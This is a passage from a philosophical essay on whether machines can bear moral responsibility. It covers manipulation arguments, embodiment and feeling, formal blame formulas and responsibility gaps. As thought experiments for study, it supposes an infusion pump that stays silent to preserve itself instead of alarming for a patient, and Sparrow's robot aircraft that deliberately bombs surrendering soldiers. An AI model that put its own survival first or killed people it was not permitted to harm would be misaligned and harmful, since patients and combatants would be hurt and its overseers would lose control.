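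Derk Pereboom uses manipulation to attack compatibilism as a whole. In his first case, neuroscientists control a man called Plum from moment to moment by stimulating his brain, so that he reasons selfishly and kills White, while meeting the usual compatibilist conditions for responsibility. In the second, they program Plum at the beginning of his life to reason in the same way. In the third, strict childhood indoctrination makes him reason that way. In the fourth, Plum grows up normally in a deterministic world. Pereboom argues that Plum isn't responsible in the first case and that no case differs relevantly from the next, so Plum isn't responsible in any of them.

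Frankfurt rejected the argument's starting point. He thought that someone given a whole new character by a manipulator is responsible for what that character leads to, because we all get our characters from causes we did not control. Others accept the starting point but reject a later step. Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, reports that Fischer excuses the Plum whose brain the scientists stimulate but not the Plum they programmed from the start. On this view, the programmed Plum's way of reasoning is his own because he has never had any other.

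Designed machines resemble the second Plum more than they resemble Beth. Beth's case disturbs us largely because the scientists overrode values she already had, and a new machine has none to override. Engineers who secretly rewrote the values of a machine that had been running for years would be doing something closer to what the dean did. Pereboom's argument also can't be used to exempt only machines from responsibility, because if it succeeds, it exempts the engineers as well.

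### Tracing the rules back

In *Artificial moral agents are infeasible with foreseeable technologies* (2015), Patrick Hew gives an argument meant to exempt machines from moral responsibility without also exempting people. He starts from the mousetrap, which deserves no praise or blame because people supplied the rule it follows. For any other system, we ask who or what supplied its rules, then who or what supplied that supplier's rules, and so on. If every such chain reaches people outside the system after finitely many steps, the system is not a moral agent, and those people bear the responsibility.

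A system doesn't pass this test just by learning. The learning pump from the previous section changed its own percentage from 20 to 40, but it used an updating procedure that its engineers wrote and that never changed. Programs that rewrite their own code fail for the same reason if the part that does the rewriting stays fixed. Hew allowed that a system might pass if it could rewrite even that part, until nothing its makers supplied remained, but he saw little prospect of such a system.

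He also doesn't think that responsibility fades as the chain gets longer. Suppose someone builds a machine that builds a machine, and so on, until the last one makes a mousetrap. It would be the same mousetrap as before, so it would be odd if merely adding steps made the first builder less responsible for it.

The usual objection is that parents and teachers supply rules too. Hew replies that an adult in her right mind is among the suppliers of her own rules, so one of her chains leads back to herself rather than ending with somebody else. That is true of most adults, but we need to know why. If the reason is that she has revised what she learned, the learning pump has done a little of that as well. If the pump's revisions don't count because its way of revising is fixed, hers may not count either, since she didn't choose the basic way her brain learns. Evolution rather than an engineer shaped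 how she learns, so the argument seems to depend on whether the original supplier was a person, and Hew doesn't explain why that should matter.

Hew's second conclusion, that people keep full responsibility, does not follow from the first. He assumes that whatever responsibility the machine lacks must belong to someone. But the engineers may have tested the pump as carefully as could reasonably be expected, and the nurse may have had no warning. Hew says those who choose to build or use an unpredictable machine take on responsibility for it. That is fair if they knew the risk and it was too high. Otherwise they may have an excuse, and showing that the machine is not to blame does not make them more blameworthy.

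### Can a designer leave room?

Gudmunsen tries to explain why it matters who originally supplied a system's character. Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä had argued that robots cannot be responsible because others engineered their character. Gudmunsen thinks this is true of every artificial system so far but need not be true of all of them. On his view, someone is not responsible for an act if its "causal source" is something that another agent did.

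He takes the idea of a causal source from Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias. It is the factor that goes most reliably with the outcome when circumstances vary. If I decide to go home, I will usually get there even if I miss a bus, and if I decide not to, I won't, so my decision is the source. But if a kidnapper was determined to take me home whatever I decided, the kidnapper is the source. In Mele's other example, a goddess called Diana assembles an embryo atom by atom so that it will become a man, Ernie, who does exactly what she wants thirty years later. Diana is the source of what Ernie does, even though he deliberates well and thinks he is acting on his own judgement.

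This gives Gudmunsen a better answer about upbringing than Hew's. Parents influence their children's habits and tastes, but they rarely fix most of what their children do as adults. Someone whose parents or cult indoctrinated her from birth may be an exception, and Gudmunsen would then excuse her for much of what she does. This roughly fits our mixed feelings about such people. Watson felt ambivalent about blaming Robert Harris for murder after reading about his terrible childhood, even though that childhood had apparently not destroyed Harris's ability to understand what he was doing.

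The weak point is that a source excuses someone only if it is an agent. Mele imagines that Beth passes through a freak electrical field that changes her just as the scientists did. Gudmunsen accepts that she would then be responsible for her new way of life, but not if somebody had arranged the field. Fischer finds it completely obscure why a distant agent should make that difference. It is hard to see what excuse Beth would have in one case but not the other, since she had equally little say in both.

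Gudmunsen concludes that the best way to make an artificial moral agent would be to let it evolve, so that natural forces rather than a designer would be the source of its conduct. He doubts that engineers could succeed by aiming to build an independent agent, because they would still choose its senses, body and other limits. But by his own test, setting those limits is not enough to rule out independence. The test is whether an agent's conduct depends more reliably on its own reasoning than on anything that someone did earlier. Nobody chooses to be unable to fly, for example, and the nurse's inability to fly doesn't explain why she ignored the screen.

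A designed machine could meet that condition without evolving. Suppose its engineers gave it some starting values and a way of questioning them, and after years of work on different wards, a hundred copies disagreed about how much risk a patient may choose to take. The engineers' decisions would explain why all the copies care about patients, but each copy's experience and reasoning would explain why one overrode a patient's refusal and another did not. Ernie's case is different, because Diana chose every atom to produce the act she wanted.

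## Does responsibility require a body, feelings or needs?

A machine could reason for itself and still have nothing at stake in what it did. Hans Jonas thought the target-seeking torpedo, which the 1943 theory counted as purposeful, already had this problem. In "A Critique of Cybernetics" (1953), he imagines a human pilot inside the torpedo, steering it toward a ship. The purpose is the pilot's. The engine and rudder help him carry it out, but his presence doesn't give them a purpose of their own. If a mechanism that steers as he did replaces him, the only part that had a purpose is gone, and Jonas sees no reason to think that the torpedo as a whole has gained one.

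He concludes that the cyberneticists confused serving a purpose with having one. The torpedo serves the purpose of the people who launch it. A pilot does too, but he also has purposes of his own, which may conflict with his orders. He might want to get home alive, for instance, or refuse to sink a hospital ship.

The argument is convincing for the torpedo because the mechanism takes over so little of what the pilot did. It steers, but it can't consider whether to attack. If engineers also built in replacements for the pilot's doubts, his loyalties and his ability to turn back, a functionalist would say that the mechanism had a purpose for the same reason the pilot did. The thought experiment doesn't refute this, so Jonas needs another reason to deny it. He finds one in the difference between machines and living things.

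Jonas thinks that only living things have needs and act on them, because an organism must keep taking in matter and renewing itself to exist. It dies if it permanently stops, whereas a machine still exists when it isn't running. In animals, need takes the form of emotions such as hunger and fear, which might keep a fox running after a hare that is still far ahead. Unlike a torpedo that misses its target, a fox that loses the hare is worse off, because it goes hungry. Jonas complained that the cybernetic picture of an animal included senses and movement but left out the emotion that connects them.

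Nahas defends a related view today, on which an artefact's function is what it contributes to some agent's goal. Explaining the goals of living things by comparing them to artefacts is therefore circular. Nahas takes an agent to be a system that pursues a particular way of life, a looser test than having a metabolism.

### Four requirements

Ticks have needs in Jonas's sense, but nobody blames them for what they do, so need could be at most one of several requirements for moral responsibility. Later philosophers have given four different reasons for doubting that machines can be moral agents.

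The first is consciousness. Himma says that a moral agent must choose freely and know right from wrong. He divides this knowledge into four abilities: using moral concepts, grasping basic principles, seeing which facts make a principle relevant, and applying it correctly in clear cases. He admits that these conditions don't mention consciousness, but he thinks they presuppose it. His argument depends on the premise that praise and censure are rational responses only to beings that can experience states like pride and shame.

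In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) argues that moral agency requires sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain. Her main premise is that someone who has never felt pain cannot understand what it means to hurt someone.

In the 2005 conference paper *A Robust View of Machine Ethics*, the philosopher Steve Torrance draws on Jonas to consider whether morality requires organic life. The paper's central premise is that morality holds only between beings that organise and maintain themselves.

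The remaining requirement is vulnerability to other people's blame, on the premise that blame makes sense only if its target has something to lose by it. Véliz relies on this premise when she says that locking a robot in a cell would be "mere staging", because only a being that values freedom can suffer from losing it.

A few imaginary beings show how far these requirements differ. A philosophical zombie, for example, is physically identical to a person and behaves exactly like one, but has no experiences.

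| Being | Conscious? | Feels pleasure and pain? | Living organism? | Can blame hurt it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghost with human feelings | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Spectator that sees and hears but minds nothing | Yes | No | No | No |
| Philosophical zombie | No | No | Yes | No |
| Company | No | No | No | Only its income and reputation |

The zombie eats, breathes and heals as we do, so anyone exempting it from responsibility must appeal to its lack of feeling, not to its body. The ghost has feelings but no metabolism. Himma's premise also requires more than consciousness, because pride feels good and shame feels bad, and the spectator, though conscious, can feel neither.

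Semler distinguishes felt consciousness from access consciousness, in which a mental state's contents are available for memory and reasoning. She agrees that a moral agent needs access consciousness. A nurse would have an excuse if her eyes registered the figure 100 but the information never reached the part of her mind that decides. Access consciousness is a function, so Semler and Himma disagree only about feeling.

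### Can you understand pain without feeling it?

Véliz imagines moral zombies that give to charity, betray their friends and apologise without feeling anything. Their actions can do good and harm, but so can a hurricane, so she asks whether they could be autonomous in a sense that matters to morality. She rejects six of the eight senses of autonomy that the philosopher Nomy Arpaly distinguishes. One is managing without other people's help, which she rejects because a tornado does that too. That leaves two senses, governing oneself and responding to reasons.

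Suppose a woman asks a moral zombie to stop standing on her foot because it hurts, and the zombie steps off. Véliz doubts that the zombie has responded to the woman's reason, since it has never felt pain. Véliz says that values are at most items on a list for such a being, perhaps with a number for how much each one matters.

Véliz adds that a list of rules can only approximate morality. A robot told never to make people cry would refuse to vaccinate children. Its programmers could add an exception, but the robot would get the next unforeseen case wrong. This seems right about lists, but it doesn't show that morality requires feeling. By definition, a moral zombie would handle the unforeseen case as well as we do, and Semler argues that a machine without consciousness needn't rely on a list of rules either. Véliz also wrote in 2021 that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons.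 People now talk language models into changing course every day, though Véliz could reply that the models treat what they read as an instruction rather than a reason.

Semler's main reply to Véliz is that we have two concepts of pain, one that comes from feeling it and another that we use to think about pain in other people. A being with only the second concept could still know that people in pain want it to stop, that pain changes how they act, and that causing it is bad. Semler thinks this is enough to work out what one owes to others. Similarly, we understand that it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, although we can't imagine what its suffering is like.

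Véliz thinks some acquaintance with pleasure and pain is enough to let us sympathise with pains we have never had. Someone who has never given birth, for example, can sympathise with a woman in labour. Semler asks why such limited experience should make so much difference. A person who has been sad but never depressed may misunderstand depression because she takes her own sadness as a guide.

Some people are born unable to feel physical pain. Suppose one of them becomes a nurse and ignores a patient who is screaming. We would blame her, and never having felt pain would not excuse her. So responsibility doesn't require having felt physical pain. But this nurse has presumably been lonely, frightened and embarrassed, which gives her some idea of what it is like for things to go badly. To test Véliz's broader claim, we would need someone who had never felt anything good or bad, and there is no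 such person. Semler accepts that her own view is partly speculative for the same reason.

Véliz also argues that moral agency is a practical question, because when something goes wrong we need to know whom to hold accountable. This fits poorly with her thought experiment. If moral zombies lived among us, their victims, lawyers and friends would never find out, so the difference between zombies and people would not affect anything those people did. The practical argument works better for the hiring and lending algorithms she has in mind, because nobody would mistake them for people.

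### What psychopaths can and cannot do

Véliz's second premise, which she takes from David Hume, is that beliefs alone don't move us to act morally, so a being without feelings would have no moral motivation. Psychopaths seem to offer a partial test of both premises, because they can be highly intelligent but show little guilt, remorse or sympathy. Unlike zombies, they feel pleasure and pain, although Véliz cites a study suggesting that the more pain they tolerate, the more callous they tend to be. They are therefore evidence about the moral emotions, but not about a complete absence of feeling.

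Much of the debate starts from a test designed for children. *Psychopaths and blame* reports that even three-year-olds distinguish two kinds of wrong. They say talking in class would be fine if the teacher allowed it, but hitting would still be wrong. The psychologist James Blair gave the test to a small group of psychopaths, who tended to say that every act in it was wrong, even if someone in authority allowed it. The proposed explanation is that people who don't feel for victims can't see how hitting differs from merely breaking a rule.

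It is puzzling, though, that the psychopaths treated conventional rules as moral ones. If they saw morality as just another set of rules, we might expect the opposite mistake, such as saying that hitting is fine when the teacher allows it. People who know that a psychologist is assessing them also have a motive to condemn everything, which would produce the same answers.

Later research points more toward motivation than understanding. Tests of moral judgement often ask whether an act is acceptable rather than whether the person would do it. In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013) found that psychopathic traits affected people's choices but not their judgements. A study described in *Beyond Trolleyology* asked some people for their own view of an act and others for society's view. Its results suggest that people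 high in psychopathy differ from others both in what they accept and in what they think society accepts.

Moral judgement may not be fully intact either. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* argues that the standard dilemmas test abstract principles, which people can apply without caring about anyone. In its experiments, which distinguished physical harm from emotional distress, psychopathic traits did affect some judgements.

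If psychopaths mostly know what is wrong but care less, the evidence fits Véliz's premise about motivation better than her premise about understanding. But then it is unclear why they should be exempt, since we usually blame people who know an act is wrong and do it anyway. Ramplin and Ayob report in *Moral responsibility in psychopathy* that philosophers tend to exempt psychopaths entirely, while clinicians and courts are more comfortable treating them as partly responsible.

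Even the arguments for exempting psychopaths may be functional. Baxter, in *Moral Responsibility and the Psychopath*, holds that psychopaths are not responsible for failing to act on a certain set of reasons, insofar as they can't respond to those reasons. On this view, the inability excuses them, whatever its cause. Semler mentions two other possibilities, that psychopaths are moral agents who behave badly or that they are exempt because they govern themselves poorly.

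A hypothetical psychopath learns to notice every moral consideration that other people notice, and to act on them about as often, but still never feels for anyone. If she lied to a patient to save herself trouble, most people would probably blame her. That would suggest that feeling mattered in ordinary psychopaths because it normally helps people notice moral considerations and act on them. Someone who would still exempt her must think that feeling matters for its own sake. Research on real psychopaths can't settle whether it does, because feeling and its effects usually occur together in people.

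### Organisms and mere machines

Torrance's position, which he calls the Robust Response, holds that organisms differ fundamentally from "mere" machines, that only organisms can have moral status in their own right, that only beings that can feel are proper subjects of moral concern or moral judgement, and that only organisms can feel. He presents it as deserving a hearing. In a revised version, *Ethics and consciousness in artificial agents*, he calls it the Organic view and accepts that it may be wrong. He also adds that a moral agent needs "empathic rationality", which a machine without feelings could not exercise.

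The case for treating organisms as special comes from the theory that living things are autopoietic. An autopoietic system, such as a cell, keeps itself going by exchanging materials with its surroundings and maintaining its boundary. Some defenders of the theory hold that this activity gives the cell a point of view, because some things help it continue and others don't. Sugar, for example, is good for a bacterium even if nobody observes it, but nothing is good for a rock in this sense.

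That is a plausible account of how purposes could begin, but it explains only the purposes of a bacterium, not moral agency. To connect the two, Torrance claims that a moral agent must also be a moral patient, and he acknowledges the difficulty with this. Suppose the owners of a ski resort let a program decide each morning whether a slope is safe to open. If it opens a dangerous one, we may be inclined to hold the program accountable in a way that we wouldn't hold a faulty cable car, even though neither has any interests we could harm. A defender of the Robust Response can say that this is accountability only in Floridi and Sanders's thin sense, but that reply assumes that full responsibility requires being a moral patient, which is the point in dispute.

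Torrance also leaves room for artificial organisms. If engineers built something autopoietic, he says, it would no longer clearly be a machine rather than an organism, and his argument wouldn't apply to it. The Robust Response is therefore compatible with people one day making a moral agent, but that agent would have to be alive in the relevant sense.

### A network with something to lose

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, the neuroscientists Man and Damasio (2019) try to design machines with needs. Engineers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and Man and Damasio ask "whose goals?", a question much like Jonas's. They answer that a machine should have the goal of preserving itself, as organisms do by homeostasis, the regulation of the body within limits that support life. They give Ashby's homeostat as an early example, and suggest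 building robots from soft materials full of sensors, so that a cut in the skin would endanger the robot, which could detect and repair the damage.

Man, Damasio and Neven (2022), in *Need is All You Need*, built a small version in software, a neural network that learns to recognise handwritten digits. Like most such networks, it has a learning rate, which sets how much it changes in response to each mistake. Unusually, the digits can affect this rate. Digits from 5 to 9 raise it and digits from 0 to 4 lower it, and the network can allow or block the effect.

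Suppose the learning rate is at its starting value of 0.005, and the network labels the next image a 7. Accepting the digit would raise the rate by a tenth of the starting value, to 0.0055. The network tests a simulated version of itself on up to 100 recent images at both rates, and accepts the digit only if 0.0055 gives more correct answers. It makes a choice like this at regular intervals, such as every 100 images.

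Man and colleagues then repeatedly swapped the labels, so that, for example, every picture of a 0 counted as a 9 and every picture of a 9 as a 0. When swaps were rare, the needful network was slightly less accurate than an ordinary one with a fixed learning rate. With a swap about every 100 images, the ordinary network did little better than guessing, while the needful one kept improving.

So giving a system something like a need can be useful, but this network may not need anything in Jonas's sense. Man and colleagues compare it to someone who must tell coffee from beer to regulate their own alertness. In their published algorithm, though, the effect depends on the label the network gives the digit, even if the label is wrong. A 3 that it mistakes for an 8 will raise its rate, as if beer would wake you up as long as you took it for coffee. The network is therefore affected more by its own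 classifications than by the digits it is actually shown.

A starving fox can die, and no one can reset it to an earlier state. If the network's learning rate goes badly wrong, the network will misread digits, but it will still exist, and an experimenter can set the rate back to 0.005.

A soft robot could come closer to having needs if it had to keep finding its own energy and rebuilding its parts from materials around it, or else fall apart beyond repair. Jonas might object that it only copies need because people designed it, but foxes are still hungry even though natural selection gave them their hunger. A better objection is that the robot doesn't feel its need. The problem is that Jonas's argument relies on two meanings of need at once. The robot has needs in the sense that it must renew itself to go on existing. If need also includes a felt concern to go on, we have to find out whether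 the robot feels anything, and we can't settle that by pointing to its metabolism or lack of one.

The designers write that feelings express the state of the body "in organisms capable of mental states", which implies that regulation alone doesn't produce feelings. They promise only machines with "equivalents to feeling".

Needing to survive wouldn't make a machine moral either. An infusion pump with a will to live and 4 per cent of its battery left might stay silent to save itself rather than sound an alarm for the patient. According to Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, Man and Damasio propose two rules for such machines: feel good, and feel empathy. They think that if a robot could already feel, an obligatory link between its feelings and those of others would make it behave ethically. But a robot that had no choice about this would resemble McCulloch's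 virtuous machine, whose builders made it unable to break the rules. Sharing someone's distress can also be a poor guide to action, since a nurse who felt every child's fear of needles as her own might put off the vaccinations.

People also care about things that have nothing to do with keeping themselves alive. A man with an hour to live can spend it writing a cruel letter to his daughter, and he is to blame for it even though his survival is no longer at stake. To be responsible, he needs to care about something and to understand what the letter will do to her. Perhaps only living things can care, but his responsibility does not come from trying to preserve himself.

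### Being sorry

Organisations are the usual counterexample to the claim that responsibility requires a body. A company does have needs of a sort, since it will cease to exist unless it keeps bringing in money and replacing staff who leave.

An organisation has no feelings of its own, and its members can't always feel remorse on its behalf. A hospital might apologise for experiments it carried out on patients 50 years ago, when everyone who took part has died or retired. The present staff may be ashamed of the hospital, but none of them can feel guilty about having done the experiments. The apology can still admit what happened, say why it was wrong, pay the families and announce new safeguards. Most of the families would rather have the apology than not, but some may still feel they didn't get what they wanted, which was for the people who did the experiments to be sorry.

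People who blame an agent seem to want several things from it, and not all of them require feeling. Semler's zombie could answer a complaint by explaining itself, admitting the fault, making up for the harm and changing its ways. But when the patient in the overdose case blames a nurse who didn't care, he also wants her to feel remorse. A being that couldn't feel anything could say the right words and mean them, in the sense that it intended to change, but it wouldn't feel the remorse he wants.

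This version of the embodied account holds up best. It doesn't require flesh, since a being without a body, such as a ghost, could feel remorse. Metabolism matters only if feeling depends on it, which Torrance proposes but doesn't establish. Jonas is right that a torpedo has no purpose of its own, but his argument from need doesn't rule out machines that maintain themselves, and a responsible agent's purposes needn't serve its survival. Véliz may be right that moral understanding depends on having felt something, but the evidence from psychopathy gives this claim little support. Himma's premise about pride and shame goes too far if it means that all praise and censure of an unfeeling being is irrational, because we have good reasons to demand explanations and redress from a hospital, which has no feelings. The premise is much more convincing when applied to the part of blame that demands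 remorse.

Whether an unfeeling agent could be morally responsible depends on how central feelings such as guilt are to responsibility. Strawson would exempt anyone incapable of guilt. That seems too strong for an agent that understood its victim's complaint, accepted it and reformed, since the victim would have received most of what he could ask for. He would still be right to think that something was missing. A functionalist about the mind can agree, and argue that remorse, like belief, can be defined by what it does. To exclude machines in principle, a defender of the embodied account would have to show that no such definition could capture remorse.

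## Can responsibility be divided among the parts of a system?

A victim who wants someone to be sorry first has to find out who should be. This is hard when many people and machines contributed to the harm, as the nurse, the manager, the engineers and the pump did in the overdose case. Computer scientists have tried to quantify such contributions.

### Votes and alarms

Something is usually considered a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. This test fails when a candidate wins an election 11–0, because no single vote made a difference and so none seems to have caused the victory. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern (2004) therefore count a vote as a cause if it would have decided the election after some other votes had changed. Its degree of responsibility is 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other votes that would have to change. Anything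 that isn't a cause has degree 0.

After an 11–0 result, five other voters would have to switch sides to make it 6–5, and then one more voter could reverse it. So *k* is 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the result is 6–5, any of the six winning voters could have reversed it alone, so *k* is 0 and each has degree 1. After a 1001–0 result, each voter has degree 1/501.

These degrees add up to 11/6 in the 11–0 election and to 6 in the 6–5 election, so they are not shares of a fixed total. Chockler and Halpern remark that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name, since the formula measures how close something came to deciding the outcome.

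Assuming the nurse would have heeded an alert, the doubled keystroke, the missing alert and her confirmation were all necessary for the overdose, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1. The formula doesn't distinguish the nurse from the two software faults.

Degree of responsibility works better as a tool for engineers than as a measure of blame or credit. Suppose a pump has three separate alarms, and any one of them would make the nurse stop an overdose. When all three sound, each has a degree of responsibility of 1/3 for the patient's safety, because the outcome would depend on that alarm only if the other two failed. An engineer can infer that the pump can lose two alarms and still be safe. When all three stay silent, each has a degree of 1 for the overdose, because any one alarm would have prevented it. It would be odd to conclude from these numbers that an alarm deserves three times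 as much blame for failing as credit for working.

The formula also does not account for the size of a contribution. Chockler and Halpern describe a porch that can hold 999 pounds and collapses after one person dumps 900 pounds of rubbish on it and another dumps 100. Both people get the same degree of responsibility, although most of us would hold the first more responsible. Chockler and Halpern suggest weighting each contribution, but that doesn't seem to help here, because removing either load would have saved the porch.

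### What people believed

Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, as the degree of responsibility that someone should have expected to bear, given what they believed before acting. To calculate it, we work out the person's degree of responsibility in each situation they thought possible, then average the results, weighted by how likely they thought each situation was.

In their example, only one of the ten marksmen in a firing squad has live bullets, and none of them knows who. That marksman has degree of responsibility 1 for the prisoner's death and the other nine have 0, but each of the ten has degree of blame 1/10. Wiener thought that blanks in a firing squad served to hide responsibility, and by this measure they also reduce it. That seems wrong if the execution was unjust, since each man still agreed to fire.

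The result also depends on which beliefs we use. A doctor gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure, and the patient dies. The doctor's degree of blame is 0 given what he actually believed, but high given what he would have believed if he had read the medical literature and measured the patient's blood pressure. The formula works with either set of beliefs, so a court would have to decide which to use.

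### What it would have cost to act differently

Chockler and Halpern deliberately left out intentions and the other actions a person could have taken. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, add both. They measure blameworthiness by how much an action raised the probability of a bad outcome compared with some alternative, and reduce it if the alternative would have demanded a greater sacrifice. If Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, we don't usually blame Bob for Tom's death.

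If *d* is the increase in probability and *c* is the extra cost of the alternative, the degree of blameworthiness is

*d* × (*N* − *c*) / *N*

*N* is larger than any of the costs, and the larger it is, the less the cost counts. If there are several alternatives, we use the one that gives the highest result. An action that didn't raise the probability has degree 0.

The table applies the formula to the nurse who presses "confirm", with made-up figures. *N* is 10, and we assume that reading the screen and correcting any error would have removed the risk.

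| The nurse's situation | Risk of overdose if she confirms | Extra cost of checking | Blameworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| She has good reason to trust the pump | 0.001 | 1 | 0.0009 |
| She knows that these pumps sometimes double a keystroke | 0.02 | 1 | 0.018 |
| She knows this, but has fourteen pumps to watch | 0.02 | 6 | 0.008 |
| She has seen the 100 and knows it is probably wrong | 0.9 | 1 | 0.81 |

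The order seems right. A heavy workload makes the nurse less blameworthy, and seeing the wrong figure makes her much more blameworthy. We can also use the risk she should have known about. For example, if she ignored a warning about the pumps, she belongs in the second row, whatever she believed.

The formula gives the same result whether or not the patient is harmed, because it uses only what someone could have known beforehand. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner cite the psychologist Fiery Cushman, who found that people judge how wrong an act was mainly by the agent's state of mind, but also consider the outcome when they decide on punishment. So the formula fits judgements of wrongness better than decisions about punishment.

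Their definition of intention separates the two nurses who set a pump to 100, one by mistake and the other to kill. Roughly, someone intends an outcome if she would have acted differently had her action not affected it. The murderer would have left the pump alone if the patient had been certain to die anyway. A careless nurse who only wanted to get to her break would still have pressed "confirm". The cyberneticists' 1943 method could not make this distinction.

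### What the formulas take for granted

In a footnote, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner set aside the problem of free will and assume "that agents always have choices". This matters in Frankfurt's example, where Jones kills Smith and Black was ready to make him do it if he wavered. If we are certain that Black would have succeeded, Jones's degree of blameworthiness is 0, even though he meant to kill Smith. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept this, but add that we could hardly be certain of Black's success. We could instead use Jones's own beliefs, which would make him highly blameworthy if he had never heard of Black. But Frankfurt wanted to show that Jones is to blame whatever Black could have done, and their formula can't express that.

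The formula doesn't determine who can be an agent either. Suppose engineers give a pump a list of possible rates, an estimate of the risk at each rate, and a score for every outcome. We can then calculate the pump's blameworthiness the same way as the nurse's. The result would usefully show how much the pump could have reduced the risk and what would have been lost by doing so. But we could treat it as blame only if we already believed that a pump can be blameworthy.

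Children raise the same problem. Chockler and Halpern discuss a child who pulls a gun's trigger out of curiosity and kills his father. The child's degree of responsibility is 1, but his degree of blame may be 0 because he didn't expect the gun to fire. The degree of blame would also be 0 for an adult who had good reason to think the gun was a toy. But the adult is excused because of what he believed, whereas a very young child would be exempt even if he knew that guns kill.

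Groups create a different difficulty, because their members' degrees of blameworthiness can add up to much less than the group's. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe fishermen who all overfish until the stocks collapse. Suppose there are a hundred of them, and each had good reason to believe that holding back alone would lower the risk of collapse by only 0.001. If holding back costs nothing, their degrees of blameworthiness add up to 0.1. But together they could have prevented the collapse, so the group, treated as a single agent, has a degree of blameworthiness close to 1. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think the 1/(*k* + 1) formula may help to distribute the group's blame among its members, but they leave the problem open.

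### Software that delegates to software

Researchers are now applying these ideas to systems of several programs that work together. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds degrees of responsibility to a formal logic for agents whose actions have uncertain results. The aim is to divide responsibility fairly among agents with different abilities.

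*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) explains why responsibility is difficult to divide in practice. In many systems made up of several programs, one program, the orchestrator, divides a job among the others. It has authority over the whole job but little access to how the other programs reason. Each of those programs controls how it carries out its task but has no information about the task's purpose. In a human organisation, the chain of command can settle who is ultimately responsible, but the paper argues that these systems have nothing equivalent. It calls for records that show how each program's contribution passed from one program to the next.

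*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) proposes a rule for using such records. For each harm, every party that helped to build, supply or run the system gets a share of responsibility between 0 and 1, based on how much it contributed and what it could reasonably have foreseen. A party that could have foreseen the harm cannot avoid responsibility by citing the system's complexity. Any responsibility left over goes to the institution. For example, if the developer of a dosing program gets 0.4, the hospital's software team 0.2 and the nurse 0.1, the hospital as a whole gets the remaining 0.3.

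This rule guarantees that the numbers add up to 1, which is useful for deciding who should pay or investigate. But it assumes there is always a full unit of responsibility to distribute. If everyone took reasonable care and the harm came from bad luck, the hospital may still owe the patient money, but it isn't to blame merely because nobody else is.

### When nobody seems to be to blame

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argues that machines that learn will cause more and more harms for which nobody can fairly be held responsible. Responsibility normally passes from the manufacturer to the user, he says, because a manual explains what the device will do and so gives the user control over it. If you burn your house down with an ordinary candle, you are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is, because candles aren't supposed to explode.

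A machine that learns while in use doesn't fit this pattern. Matthias imagines a vehicle on Mars that records what different kinds of ground look like and how hard each was to cross, and uses those records to choose its route. One day it drives into a hole, though the operator gave no command to do so. The programmer wrote a sensible learning procedure, but the vehicle acted on information it gathered after landing.

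We can't solve this by testing the machine more thoroughly before releasing it. Matthias describes lifts in a tower that should learn to wait at the 34th floor during a week-long conference there, and to stop doing so afterwards. They learn by trial and error, so some errors are part of how they work. If one leaves an executive stranded for half an hour and she misses an important meeting, the manufacturer couldn't have predicted that particular failure.

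But the manufacturer could have estimated how often such failures would happen. Matthias dismisses these statistics because knowing that 97 per cent of lifts run close to their best does not rule out errors. This standard is too strict, since we often blame people for taking risks without expecting them to foresee the exact result. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula needs only probabilities. A manufacturer could be blameworthy for selling a lift with a high risk of trapping people, even if nobody knew when or where that would happen.

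If the risk was low and worth taking, there may be nobody to blame, but this can also happen without learning machines. Matthias describes a technician who steers a Mars vehicle from Earth and loses it in a sandstorm because his signals take twenty minutes to arrive. Nobody is responsible, and society shares the cost through taxes or insurance. A responsibility gap also requires that blame seem due, and it isn't obvious that blame seems due when a lift with a good record makes someone late.

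### A war crime without a criminal

Blame seems much more clearly due in the case Sparrow describes in *Killer Robots* (2007), where a robot aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. It has made no mistake about who they are. It may have calculated that guarding them would be too great a burden. If a human pilot did this for the same reason, it would be a war crime.

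Sparrow considers three candidates for blame. The programmers may have warned the army of the risk, and they couldn't predict the choices of a weapon that learns. If the weapon really chooses its own targets, Sparrow thinks it is unfair to hold the officer who launched it responsible for that choice, even though the officer might seem to be in the same position as one who orders artillery fire knowing that some shells will miss.

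The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Sparrow holds that we can blame only what we could in principle punish, and that punishment has to make its target suffer. Docking a robot's wages or giving it electric shocks would count as punishment only if its suffering could move us to sympathy, and to remorse if we found we had punished it unjustly. He doubts that a robot will ever suffer in this way. If one did, sending it to war to spare soldiers' lives would have little point, because we should care about losing it as we care about losing soldiers.

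Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be wrong. He argues that we owe it to our enemies that someone can answer for the decision to kill them. Cogley calls this the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection in *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*.

One weakness in Sparrow's argument is the assumption that when an agent acts autonomously, nobody else can be responsible for what it does. Someone who hires a killer is to blame for the murder, although the killer chose to commit it. Sparrow compares robots to child soldiers, who can make decisions but aren't fully responsible for them, and says that commanders don't control these children. But that lack of control is part of why it is so wrong to give a child a rifle, and we blame the commander for what follows.

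Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, also rejects Sparrow's conclusion, and argues that we can use the military chain of command to determine who is responsible for what a robot does. This works well if somebody in the chain was reckless. But suppose a weapon kills prisoners after years of tests showed it was far less likely to do so than human pilots. The officer who launched it might have made the best available choice. The prisoners' families would still know that the decision to kill was made by something that could not be sorry. That seems to leave a gap in responsibility, although a much narrower one than Sparrow describes.

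### Blaming the nearest person

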